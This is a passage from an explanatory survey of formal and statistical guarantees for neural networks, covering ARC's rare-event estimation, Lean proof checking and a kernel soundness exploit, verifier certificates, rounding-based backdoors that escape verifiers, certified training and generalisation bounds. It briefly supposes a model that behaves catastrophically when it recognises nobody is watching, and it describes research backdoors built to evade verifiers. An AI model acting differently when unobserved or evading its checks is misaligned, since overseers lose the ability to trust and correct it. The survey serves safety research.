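Their best method that used the model's internal values split each sample's values in the last hidden layer into two parts. It treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part, which turned n samples into n² artificial ones. This did much better than plain sampling, but importance sampling, an older technique, did better still. Importance sampling draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for having done so. The comparison is weak evidence about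 ARC's larger ambitions, since the method used only the last hidden layer.

Gabriel Wu had more success with a small recurrent network trained on a toy task. Ordinary training cannot optimise accuracy directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no answers. A mechanistic estimate of the accuracy changes smoothly, and training on it made the network more accurate than the standard objective could. In 2025, ARC also reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the final layer of weights is trained.

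Most of the newer results still concern random networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls trained networks challenging "even for tiny models" in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), and invites the public to improve its methods for random ones. The first full round used networks with 32 layers of 256 units, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). The best public account of the results is *Predicting a network without running it* (2026), a blog post by jamesrahenry, an entrant who came 133rd of 311. Formulas alone did worse than sampling with carefully spaced inputs. One team calculated that even a perfect version of the standard formula method would have come only about fifth.

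The second round, which closed in October, used wider, shallower networks, with 16 layers of 1,024 units each. One entrant's report, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), describes averaging a formula's estimate with a sampling estimate, weighted three to one, which improved on its baseline by about 25%. Mixtures like this may be the most practical estimators, but they break the rule against trusting samples. As of November 2026, ARC's list of research posts included nothing newer on trained networks.

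### The danger of missing structure

Random sampling comes with a statistical guarantee about its error, at least for inputs from the same source, but a heuristic estimate for a particular trained network does not. Such an estimate can also be dangerously low. In the example of the three conditions, suppose the model has learned to recognise when nobody is watching, and this triggers all three at once. The true probability of a catastrophe would then be one in a million, and the estimate based on independence would be too low by a factor of 10¹².

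One can check estimates of common behaviour by running the network, but this is impossible for the very rare behaviour that makes the method attractive. Surprise accounting doesn't solve this by itself, because it can only account for behaviour that somebody has already observed. In the Boolean circuit, the remaining 107 bits showed that something was missing only because somebody had already seen that the output was always TRUE.

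ARC proposes building the explanation while the network is training. It accepts that searching the finished weights for an explanation may be hopeless in the worst case, since most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC hopes to avoid unscrambling anything by recording each piece of structure as training adds it. This would help a developer who controls the training, but not an outsider who receives only the finished weights. It also depends on the recording method detecting every important kind of structure when it appears.

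In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, divides the plan into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. The second, riskier bet is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, and he puts the chance of this below 50%. The history of mathematics is only weak evidence for the second bet, because people found both the phenomena and the explanations by hand, while gradient descent has so far produced phenomena without explanations. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

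## Checking the result in a proof assistant

ARC gives up certainty so that its estimates can cover more behaviour. Other researchers want more certainty than a verifier provides, because verifiers contain bugs, as the wrong answers in the 2026 competition showed. They use proof assistants, programs in which people state theorems and a small core checks every step of the proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean as the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can use.

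### How Lean checks a theorem

The earlier claim about |x − y| is short enough to prove in full:

```
import Mathlib

theorem bound (x y : ℝ) (h1 : 0 ≤ x) (h2 : x ≤ 1)
    (h3 : 0 ≤ y) (h4 : y ≤ 1) :
    max 0 (x - y) + max 0 (y - x) ≤ 1 := by
  rcases le_total x y with h | h
  · rw [max_eq_left (by linarith : x - y ≤ 0),
        max_eq_right (by linarith : 0 ≤ y - x)]
    linarith
  · rw [max_eq_right (by linarith : 0 ≤ x - y),
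        max_eq_left (by linarith : y - x ≤ 0)]
    linarith
```

Everything before ":=" is the statement, and the rest is instructions for building a proof. The first instruction splits the problem into the cases x ≤ y and y ≤ x. In each case, "rw" replaces the two maxima with their values, and "linarith" tries to prove the goal by adding up known inequalities. When x ≤ y, for example, the goal becomes y − x ≤ 1, which follows from y ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x.

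Programs like linarith are complicated and may have bugs, so Lean requires them to produce a proof term, an expression that spells out every use of every logical rule. In Lean's logic, a form of type theory, each statement is a type and a proof of it is an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof, the core (which Lean's developers call the kernel) works out the type of the expression and compares it with the statement. If linarith produces an incorrect proof, the core rejects it because the types do not match. The core checks every proof this way, so it does not matter whether a person or an AI wrote the instructions.

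### What users still have to trust

Users must trust the axioms, the proof assistant's core and the theorem's statement. The axioms are the easiest to check. For a theorem named "bound", the command "#print axioms bound" lists every axiom the proof depends on. Lean's manual names three standard axioms that should cause no concern. If "sorryAx" appears, the proof has a gap. Any other entry may be an assumption someone added.

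The core is small but can still be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), explains what went wrong. When somebody defines a certain kind of type, the core generates auxiliary types from it. In this step, the core dropped unused parameters before checking them. A nonsensical expression in such a parameter could make the core accept a proof of "false", from which every statement follows. The developers pushed a fix an hour after they received a short version of the exploit. Ordinary proofs would not have triggered the bug, because the exploit required a program that bypasses Lean's usual checks and sends definitions directly to the core.

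Users can also export a proof and run it through a second core. The false disproof also passed nanoda, one such core, by exploiting an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had fixed only about a week earlier. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that Lean's core does too much, and knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the original core missed. Within days, an AI specialised in cybersecurity found further mistakes in Lean's core, and according to de Moura nanoda caught all of them. These were deliberate tests, not published false theorems, but they show that a second core adds protection.

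Since October, Lean has come with four additional cores. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a proof of "false" unless set theory is inconsistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. This assurance is partly circular, because the official core checked the consistency proof. A compiler bug could also still produce a wrong answer, though a translation of con-leche into the programming language Rust reduces that risk.

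Even a perfect core cannot tell whether a statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives this example:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

A Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that covers all natural numbers is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove the statement. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) uses such a subtraction in a version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. With this change, the primes 3 and 3 work for every even number from 6 upwards. All six available checks correctly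 accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true.

### A network inside Lean

A theorem about a neural network has to include a definition of the network, which is another place where such mistakes can occur. Engineers usually train a network in a program such as PyTorch, export it to a standard file format, and give the file to a verifier. Each conversion can change the function slightly. If the exporter changes which positions a language model can attend to, the verifier may prove a true theorem about a different network from the one people use.

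*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) replaces this chain with a single definition in Lean. The user writes a model much as in PyTorch, and TorchLean translates it into a graph of basic operations such as matrix multiplication and ReLU. The same graph can work on different kinds of number. With real numbers, it defines the function that theorems are about. With 32-bit numbers, the user can run and train it. With intervals, it performs bound propagation. The size of each table of numbers is part of its type, so Lean rejects a model with mismatched sizes before anyone runs it.

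Training a network requires calculating how its output changes with each weight. Backpropagation, the standard method, works backwards through the graph and adds up the contributions from every place where a value is used. In the earlier network y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5), the input feeds two units. At x = 0.3 their contributions to the derivative are 1 and 0, so the derivative is 1. At x = 0.7 they are 1 and −1, so the derivative is 0. In their main theorem, George and colleagues prove that backpropagation gives the true derivative for any graph whose operations have correct derivative rules. The theorem excludes points such as x = 0, where a ReLU has no derivative.

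| Part of TorchLean | Status |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation with real numbers | proved, given a correct rule for each operation |
| Translation from program to graph | proved for a limited class of programs |
| Interval and CROWN bounds | proved for some operations |
| Model of 32-bit arithmetic | proved to match correct rounding, apart from overflow and similar cases |
| Bounds from outside solvers | a program written in Lean rechecks them |
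| GPU code and the hardware's own arithmetic | assumed to match the definitions |

The gaps disclosed in this list are large. Networks of any significant size run on GPUs, and nobody has proved that the GPU code computes the same function as the graph. George and colleagues treat any such agreement as an explicit assumption, which at least makes clear what has to be tested instead of proved.

TorchLean is also a much weaker verifier than the specialised tools. On 30 robustness claims about networks that classify handwritten digits, its best methods certified six, while an outside solver produced bounds that would certify 13. Even the six are not theorems in the full sense, because the program that checked them, though written in Lean, used the computer's ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which Lean's core cannot reason about. TorchLean can model 32-bit arithmetic exactly, but this is slow.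 One stage of training a controller took about 1,212 seconds this way, compared with 0.015 seconds in PyTorch.

### Certificates for a verifier's verdict

Another option is to keep the fast verifier and have it output evidence that a simpler program can check. A counterexample is already such evidence. When the verifier proves a property, it can output a certificate that records how it split the problem into cases and why none of them contains a counterexample.

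Take the same network again, with a = max(0, x), b = max(0, x − 0.5) and the claim that y = a − b never exceeds 0.6. A counterexample would need a − b > 0.6. The certificate splits on whether the first unit is on:

1. If it is off, then a = 0. The second unit gives b ≥ 0. Together with a − b > 0.6, these add up to 0 > 0.6.
2. If it is on, then a = x. The second unit gives b ≥ x − 0.5. Together with a − b > 0.6, these add up to 0 > 0.1.

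Both results are contradictions, so there is no counterexample. In general, the constraints have to be multiplied by suitable numbers before they are added, and the certificate lists these numbers. Farkas's lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities, guarantees that such numbers exist whenever the constraints have no solution. The checker only has to multiply and add, even when the verifier needed a long search to find the numbers.

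Checking a single case takes little computation. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time grows linearly with the number of nonzero entries in the constraints and with the length of the numbers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that a case with d variables never needs more than d + 1 nonzero multipliers. However, there can be so many cases that their total size becomes the problem.

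Verifiers also make certificates larger by recording facts the proof never uses. A verifier derives many small lemmas, such as "this ReLU's output is at most 5, so its input is too", before it is clear which ones the proof will need. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) work backwards from the contradiction in each case, keep the lemmas it depends on, and delete the rest. They then look for remaining lemmas that the proof can do without. Their best method made certificates 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. These savings are useful but do not change how certificate size grows with the number of cases.

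The checker must itself be reliable. Marabou, the verifier used in this work, has a built-in checker, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that this checker is written in C++ and calculates with rounded numbers. Researchers have since built a checker in Imandra, a language that supports proofs about programs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls the Imandra checker the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

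Another way to get smaller certificates is to prove the claim for a smaller network. Suppose two units always output between 0.9 and 1 for the permitted inputs, and a unit in the next layer receives twice the first plus three times the second. One can delete both units and replace their contribution with "some number between 4.5 and 5". The smaller network allows every output that the original can produce, and perhaps some others. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose a certificate with two parts. One part proves that the claim holds for the smaller network, and the other proves that each replacement was valid. If the smaller network has a counterexample that the original does not share, the method refines the smaller network and tries again. They describe this work as preliminary and have not yet measured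 how much it saves.

Certificates could settle doubts like those about ACT, the competition tool whose reported success on 200 proofs about vision transformers looked suspicious. But the multipliers described here work only for networks made of linear pieces, so transformers would need a different kind of certificate.

### Learning theory in Lean

Researchers have also formalised theorems about learning itself. In 2017 Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill used an early version of Lean to build Certigrad, a system for training networks with random components. They proved that the gradients it computes are correct on average. As with TorchLean, the proof used real numbers while the program ran on rounded ones.

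Most later work concerns generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. In 2019 Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart formalised one for neural networks in the proof assistant Coq, but only for a finite set of possible weights. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, removed that restriction. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

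gap ≤ 2R + b√(2 log(1/δ)/n),

where n is the number of training examples, b limits the size of the loss, and R measures how well the models under consideration can fit random noise. The gap is the largest difference between training and true error for any of these models.

Textbooks tend to skip over the condition that the largest gap must have a well-defined probability distribution for the statement to make sense. This is automatic if the models can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but not if the weights can be any real numbers. Sonoda and colleagues had to deal with this before Lean would accept the proof. Their main additional condition is that the loss depends continuously on the weights, so the largest gap stays the same when only a countable set of weights, such as the rational numbers, is considered.

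*Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (Gupta, 2026) examines a similar assumption in another standard theorem, which says that a class of yes/no classifiers is learnable if it is not too flexible. Recent work had made the assumption explicit, and Gupta showed with a Lean proof that a weaker one is enough. But the assumption cannot be dropped entirely. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) constructs a very inflexible class and a learning rule that fits every training example but still fails to learn in the sense the theorem guarantees.

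These discoveries improve the theory but make little difference to networks in use. A computer can represent only finitely many settings of the weights, and the problem never arises for a finite set.

Some projects record what they have left out. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) lists where its Lean statements differ from its prose. For example, Lean checks the full proof of the lower bound, but the proof of the upper bound assumes several results from other papers.

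### What AI did to the cost

In 2005 Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took a week of work. Language models have since greatly reduced the work required, mostly in 2026.

| Project | Who wrote the proofs | Lines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture on packing spheres | people | about 500,000 | about 20 work-years |
| Tools of statistical learning theory | Claude Code, with people planning | about 30,000 | about 500 supervised hours |
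| Large parts of a topology textbook | AI | 130,000 | two weeks |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | AI | 13 million | 11 days |

The second row comes from *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026). They broke the theorems into smaller lemmas and had Claude Opus 4.5 prove them. The other rows come from Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. Line counts overstate the progress somewhat, because AI-written proofs are often longer than necessary. People cut one such proof, on sphere packing in 24 dimensions, from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

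*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) estimates that formalising OpenAI's 166-page paper would have taken people about 133,000 hours at the old rate, and reports that OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The estimate assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long to formalise as a textbook page. The saving in human labour is clearly very large, but the ratio does not measure the saving in money, because it compares hours of human work with elapsed time on an unknown number of machines.

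### Reading "checked in Lean"

As proofs get longer, fewer people read them, and "checked in Lean" can mean less than it seems to. Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, recommends several tests for AI-written code, including comparing the main statement in Lean with the one in the paper. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. The code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries instead.

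Reading the statement alone can be a lot of work. The company Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

Another test is to compile the code, though this can take a lot of memory. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic had to provide a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. What appears on the screen can also be wrong. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in Lean's text handling, outside the core, that put check marks beside a nonsensical proof.

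Comparator, a tool available on the package site Reservoir, automates part of the audit. Someone writes the intended statement in one file and lists the permitted axioms. The tool then checks whether the AI's file proves that statement from those axioms. It doesn't check whether the intended statement is right, and it relies on the cores it runs being correct. The July 2026 exploit worked even with Comparator, according to the release note from Lean (2026).

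An AI-written Lean proof may also differ from the written proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish finding any Lean proof of a statement from faithfully translating a written argument into Lean. An AI that only has to pass Lean's checks can change the argument wherever the original is unclear or wrong. They show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to its written proof. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it does not show that the written argument is correct.

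They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. So no program can translate such prose correctly every time, but people can still compare a particular translation with its source.

The distinction matters for neural networks because people often want to know why a network behaves as it does. Suppose an AI produces a Lean proof that a network never gives a certain output, together with a readable explanation of the mechanism. If the proof passes Lean's check, that supports the guarantee but not the explanation, since the proof might consist of thousands of cases unrelated to the mechanism described.

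### Have proofs about networks become cheap?

General theorems, which cover every network of a certain kind, now take much less work to prove because AI can write the proofs, as it can for other mathematics. The correctness of backpropagation is one example. Another is the correctness of a certificate checker, which con-leche suggests AI could now prove. The theorems behind compact proofs, which establish that a program's bound is valid for all possible weights, would also be natural candidates for AI to prove.

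A guarantee about one trained network is different because most of its proof is calculation. An AI that writes proofs quickly does not reduce the number of cases a verifier has to examine or tighten a bound that is too loose. It might help indirectly by inventing better methods, much as Claude helped build the verifier Vibecheck. The robustness claims TorchLean certified were about small image classifiers, and none of the projects described here has certified the behaviour of a large language model.

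Stating the theorem is the main difficulty only for some claims. A robustness statement takes a line or two plus the network's definition, and the calculation is the hard part. The definition contains all the weights, usually too many for anyone to proofread, so one has to trust the program that loads them. For a claim such as "the model is not deceptive", there is no agreed formula to give to Lean, and making proofs easier to produce does not help until somebody writes that formula.

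## Judging what a guarantee says about the deployed system

If the formula is right, a verifier has proved it, and a trusted program has checked the proof, then the theorem is true, but only of a mathematical function and a stated set of inputs. People use a program running on particular hardware. Its arithmetic differs from the theorem's, and most of the inputs it receives will be new. Networks that are easy to prove things about also tend to be less accurate.

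### Rounding

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. The 32-bit format, the default in most machine learning software, keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can store 16,777,216, which is 2²⁴, but the next whole number it can store is 16,777,218. The order of addition therefore matters:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

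In the first line, the computer rounds the sum in brackets back down to 16,777,216. A layer of a network adds hundreds or thousands of products, and the order of addition often depends on the hardware and how the software divides the work. *TAO* (2025) notes that the same network can therefore give slightly different outputs on different runs.

Rounding can break even a simple property. In exact arithmetic, the function x / (1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU, never falls as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that the 32-bit version can fall, giving 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

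Such errors are normally tiny, but an attacker can make a network's answers depend on them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (*No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025) took a network that labels 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly and added units whose output depends on how the computer rounds. One such unit computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. If the result is 0, other added units change the network's answers. The altered network still got 98.11% of digits right in 64-bit arithmetic, but only 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version's answers depended on the order of addition. In PyTorch on a GPU, it got 0.11% right when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in groups of ten.

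Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on these networks, including β-CROWN, which the competition winner α,β-CROWN builds on. All eight detected the easiest of the three backdoors that react to the order of addition, but missed the hardest one and the backdoor that reacts to precision. The hardest one never activated in the eight environments the researchers tried, so it shows a flaw in the proofs but not a working attack, whereas the precision backdoor did work. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not have exposed the 32-bit version of the precision backdoor, because that network is harmless as a function of real numbers.

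One repair is to fix the order of every addition in the deployed program and have the verifier use the same order, precision and rounding. Interval bounds are then sound for the program too. If the order can vary, the verifier has to allow for every possible order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst one is NP-hard.

One could also verify the program's code instead of the mathematical function. This addresses the right object but is far from practical. Manino and colleagues tried it with eight leading software verifiers on 912 small test cases. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%, and they could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

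### Certificates that allow for rounding

A more successful repair comes from Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. It builds on a very fast kind of robustness check. Let m be the winning label's lead over another label, and let L be the most that this lead can change per unit of distance between inputs. If

m > L × ε,

no input within distance ε can reverse the lead. Distance here is the straight-line distance over all pixels together, so the values of ε are not comparable with those for changes to each pixel separately.

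Other researchers had built a formally verified program that performs this check in exact fractions. Murray looked for inputs that the program wrongly certified because the network's own arithmetic is rounded. Murray found such inputs for three ordinary networks, but only when ε was around a millionth or less. A search at the usual, larger values found none.

Murray then sabotaged the networks by adding a huge constant in one layer and subtracting its effect in the next. The two cancel almost perfectly in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic

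(1,000,000 + 0.04) − 1,000,000 = 0.0625,

because the format stores numbers of that size only in steps of 1/16. The sabotaged digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, the search found a permitted change that altered the label. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. So rounding hardly matters for an honestly trained network of this kind, but it matters a great deal if whoever supplied the weights is not trustworthy.

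The corrected check is

m − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where m is now the lead that the computer calculates, E₁ limits the rounding error in the lead for the original input, and E₂ does the same for every input within ε. Both are necessary because L applies only to exact arithmetic. The argument has to go from the computed lead to the exact one, across to the other input, and back to a computed lead. The new check rejects all the false certificates that Murray had found, at some cost:

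| Images | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, allowing for rounding | The same, with extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The measurements come from running the network once in 64-bit arithmetic to see how large the rounding errors really are. The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because its inputs are very large compared with the permitted change, and rounding errors grow with the size of the input. The size of the network is not the cause, since one with the same design lost only 1.2 percentage points on handwritten characters. The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, which is a serious limitation because large language models usually run in 16 bits or fewer.

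Rounding also complicates refuting claims. The yearly verification competition used to accept counterexamples that violated the specification's limits by a small tolerance. One tool could then prove a claim while another submitted a counterexample just outside the permitted set, and both answers could count as correct. Under the stricter rule for 2026 that Ladner and colleagues describe, the input must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers calculate the output with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output clearly violates the claim, the counterexample overrides other tools' proofs. If it falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets its points, but the proofs stand. The fixed program rounds too, so a borderline verdict might be different on another machine. The rule makes verdicts reproducible, which is enough for a competition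 but not for a safety case.

### The price in accuracy

Ordinary training often produces networks that no verifier can certify. Certified training tries to avoid this. For each training image, it calculates an upper limit on the network's loss over all permitted changes to the image, for example with interval bounds, and adjusts the weights to reduce that limit. The resulting networks have tighter bounds, but they fit the original images less well.

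*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes three common measures of accuracy. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that the network labels correctly and a verifier proves robust. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network labels correctly and for which a strong attack finds no change that causes an error. The true share of images on which the network is both correct and robust lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

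The six image classifiers that Kaulen contributed to the 2026 competition came from a leading method of this kind. Ladner and colleagues report their accuracy, with the 1,000-second limit mentioned earlier:

| Images and permitted change per pixel | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
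| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Ordinary networks label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Training a network to provably withstand pixel changes of up to 8/255, which are hard to see, lowers standard accuracy by more than 30 percentage points, and the proofs still cover barely a third of the images. Few people would accept this tradeoff unless they expected a deliberate attack.

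Timeouts also make the certified figures hard to interpret. The wider version of the first network had a certified accuracy almost six points lower, but its share of timeouts was nearly eight points higher, so it may be at least as robust and only harder to verify.

The figures for 8/255 may not be the best available, since *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) considers methods based on the constant L clearly superior there. At 2/255, the paper's own method improved standard accuracy by 1.76 points and certified accuracy by 0.92. The paper describes these gains as in line with the best recent advances, so at this rate the gap will not close soon.

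Certified accuracy is also only an average over test images. A new photograph has no proof until a verifier has examined it. Murray's check takes a few milliseconds, so a system could run it on every new input, but branch and bound can take 1,000 seconds, which is too slow for a car. One can only make statistical claims about inputs before they arrive.

### Bounds on the error for new data

Generalisation bounds, which limit the error on similar new data, make such claims. The simplest kind that is useful for large networks depends on how briefly one can describe the network. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, give it in this form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

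true error ≤ training error + Δ√((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Here L is the length of the network's description in bits, n is the number of training examples, and Δ is the range of the loss, which is 1 if the loss just counts mistakes. (This L has nothing to do with the one in the robustness check.)

The proof starts with one network chosen in advance. When Δ is 1, the probability that its training error is below its true error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). But training selects the network using the data, so the bound has to hold for all possible networks at once. We therefore divide the permitted failure probability δ among them, giving a network with an L-bit description the share δ × 2^(−L). These shares add up to at most δ if no description is the beginning of another. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ × 2^(−L) and solving for t gives the formula.

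A network with a million 32-bit weights has a description of 32 million bits. With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the formula limits its true error to the training error plus about 1,490 percentage points. Such a bound is called vacuous, because no error rate exceeds 100%. The description would have to fit into about 1,440 bits, the length of 180 characters of text, to reduce the gap between the training error and the bound to 10 points.

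Classical bounds failed for a related reason, because they depend on what a type of network could learn rather than on what a particular network has learned. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on pictures with random labels, and the networks learned the labels perfectly. Since some networks of that type have only memorised noise, a bound that applies equally to all of them cannot guarantee accuracy on new pictures. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the failure of such bounds mostly to the enormous number of parameters.

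Description length distinguishes a network that has memorised random labels from one trained on real labels. Reproducing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, which makes the gap in the formula larger than 100 percentage points, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee for a network that has memorised them. A network trained on real labels may have a much shorter description, but someone has to find it before the bound can use it.

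The first success with large networks used PAC-Bayes bounds, which cover a random network whose weights are sampled from a region around the trained values. If nearly all weights in that region work well, one need not specify them precisely. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite, 2017) used this approach to obtain non-vacuous bounds for networks with millions of parameters and only tens of thousands of training examples. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) compressed trained networks with standard tools and used the compressed size in the bound, obtaining non-vacuous bounds for much larger image classifiers. Both results apply to an altered network, not to the original.

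Newer bounds apply to the original, unmodified network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) gives a bound that is non-vacuous for every ImageNet model it tested, although the bound can be loose when there are few examples. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) proves with 95% confidence that one CIFAR-10 classifier has an error of at most 12.4%.

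### Language models

Words in a text depend on each other, so a simple bound has to count each document as one example. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) report in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, and that compressing a model enough to get a useful bound ruins the model. Their bound instead uses each token, given the text before it, as an example, which provides far more examples.

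They illustrate it with a typical model that has one parameter for every 20 training tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000. Its training loss is about 2, and if each parameter takes up three bits, its loss on new tokens is at most about 1.8 higher. A loss of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7 equally likely tokens. The bound guarantees that on new tokens this number is at most about 45, compared with 50,000 for guessing at random.

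Qiu and colleagues found much shorter descriptions by describing the training instead of the weights. A student model generates batches of training text from its own predictions. A teacher model, trained on real data, picks one, and the student trains on it. The description records only which batch the teacher picked at each step. Where the two models' predictions agree, almost any batch is suitable, so recording the choice takes few bits. Anyone with the student's starting weights and the list of choices can repeat the training exactly.

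This takes roughly one bit per parameter. With that value, the rough calculation above gives a gap of about 0.7 instead of 1.8. For models with up to billions of parameters, the new bounds are tighter than those Qiu and colleagues calculated for 4-bit weights, even when they assumed that the rounding did no harm. However, the bound covers the student, not the teacher, which is the model trained in the normal way.

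"Non-vacuous" can still mean very little, as a comparison of *Escaping Parameter Space* with *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) shows:

| Model | Measured | Proven limit | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 | 19.4% error | 44.6% | 99% |
| Small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 | 12.3% error | 31.9% | 90% |
| GPT-2 small | 7.4 bits per token | 14.8 bits | 15.6 bits |
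| Gemma-2B | 6.4 bits per token | 13.6 bits | 18.0 bits |

The limit for GPT-2 small is equivalent to choosing among about 29,000 tokens out of 50,000. Nobody would use a model that bad.

Bounds on accuracy are easier to interpret. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a model with 4 billion parameters, further trained on problems with checkable answers. They treated the original model as given, so only the changes to it count towards the description. They trained a teacher without restrictions, then trained a student to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, and rounded each of these to one of five values. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, its guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above the original model's and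 within 6% to 11% of its own measured accuracy.

These impressive figures hold only for new problems from the same source as the training problems, and only if the original model had not already trained on those problems. That second condition is hard to confirm because several of the data sets are public. For problems from a different source, Zhu and colleagues suggest collecting a fresh set with known answers. Description length then drops out of the formula, because nobody used the fresh set to choose the model.

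### Whether a bound explains why a network generalises

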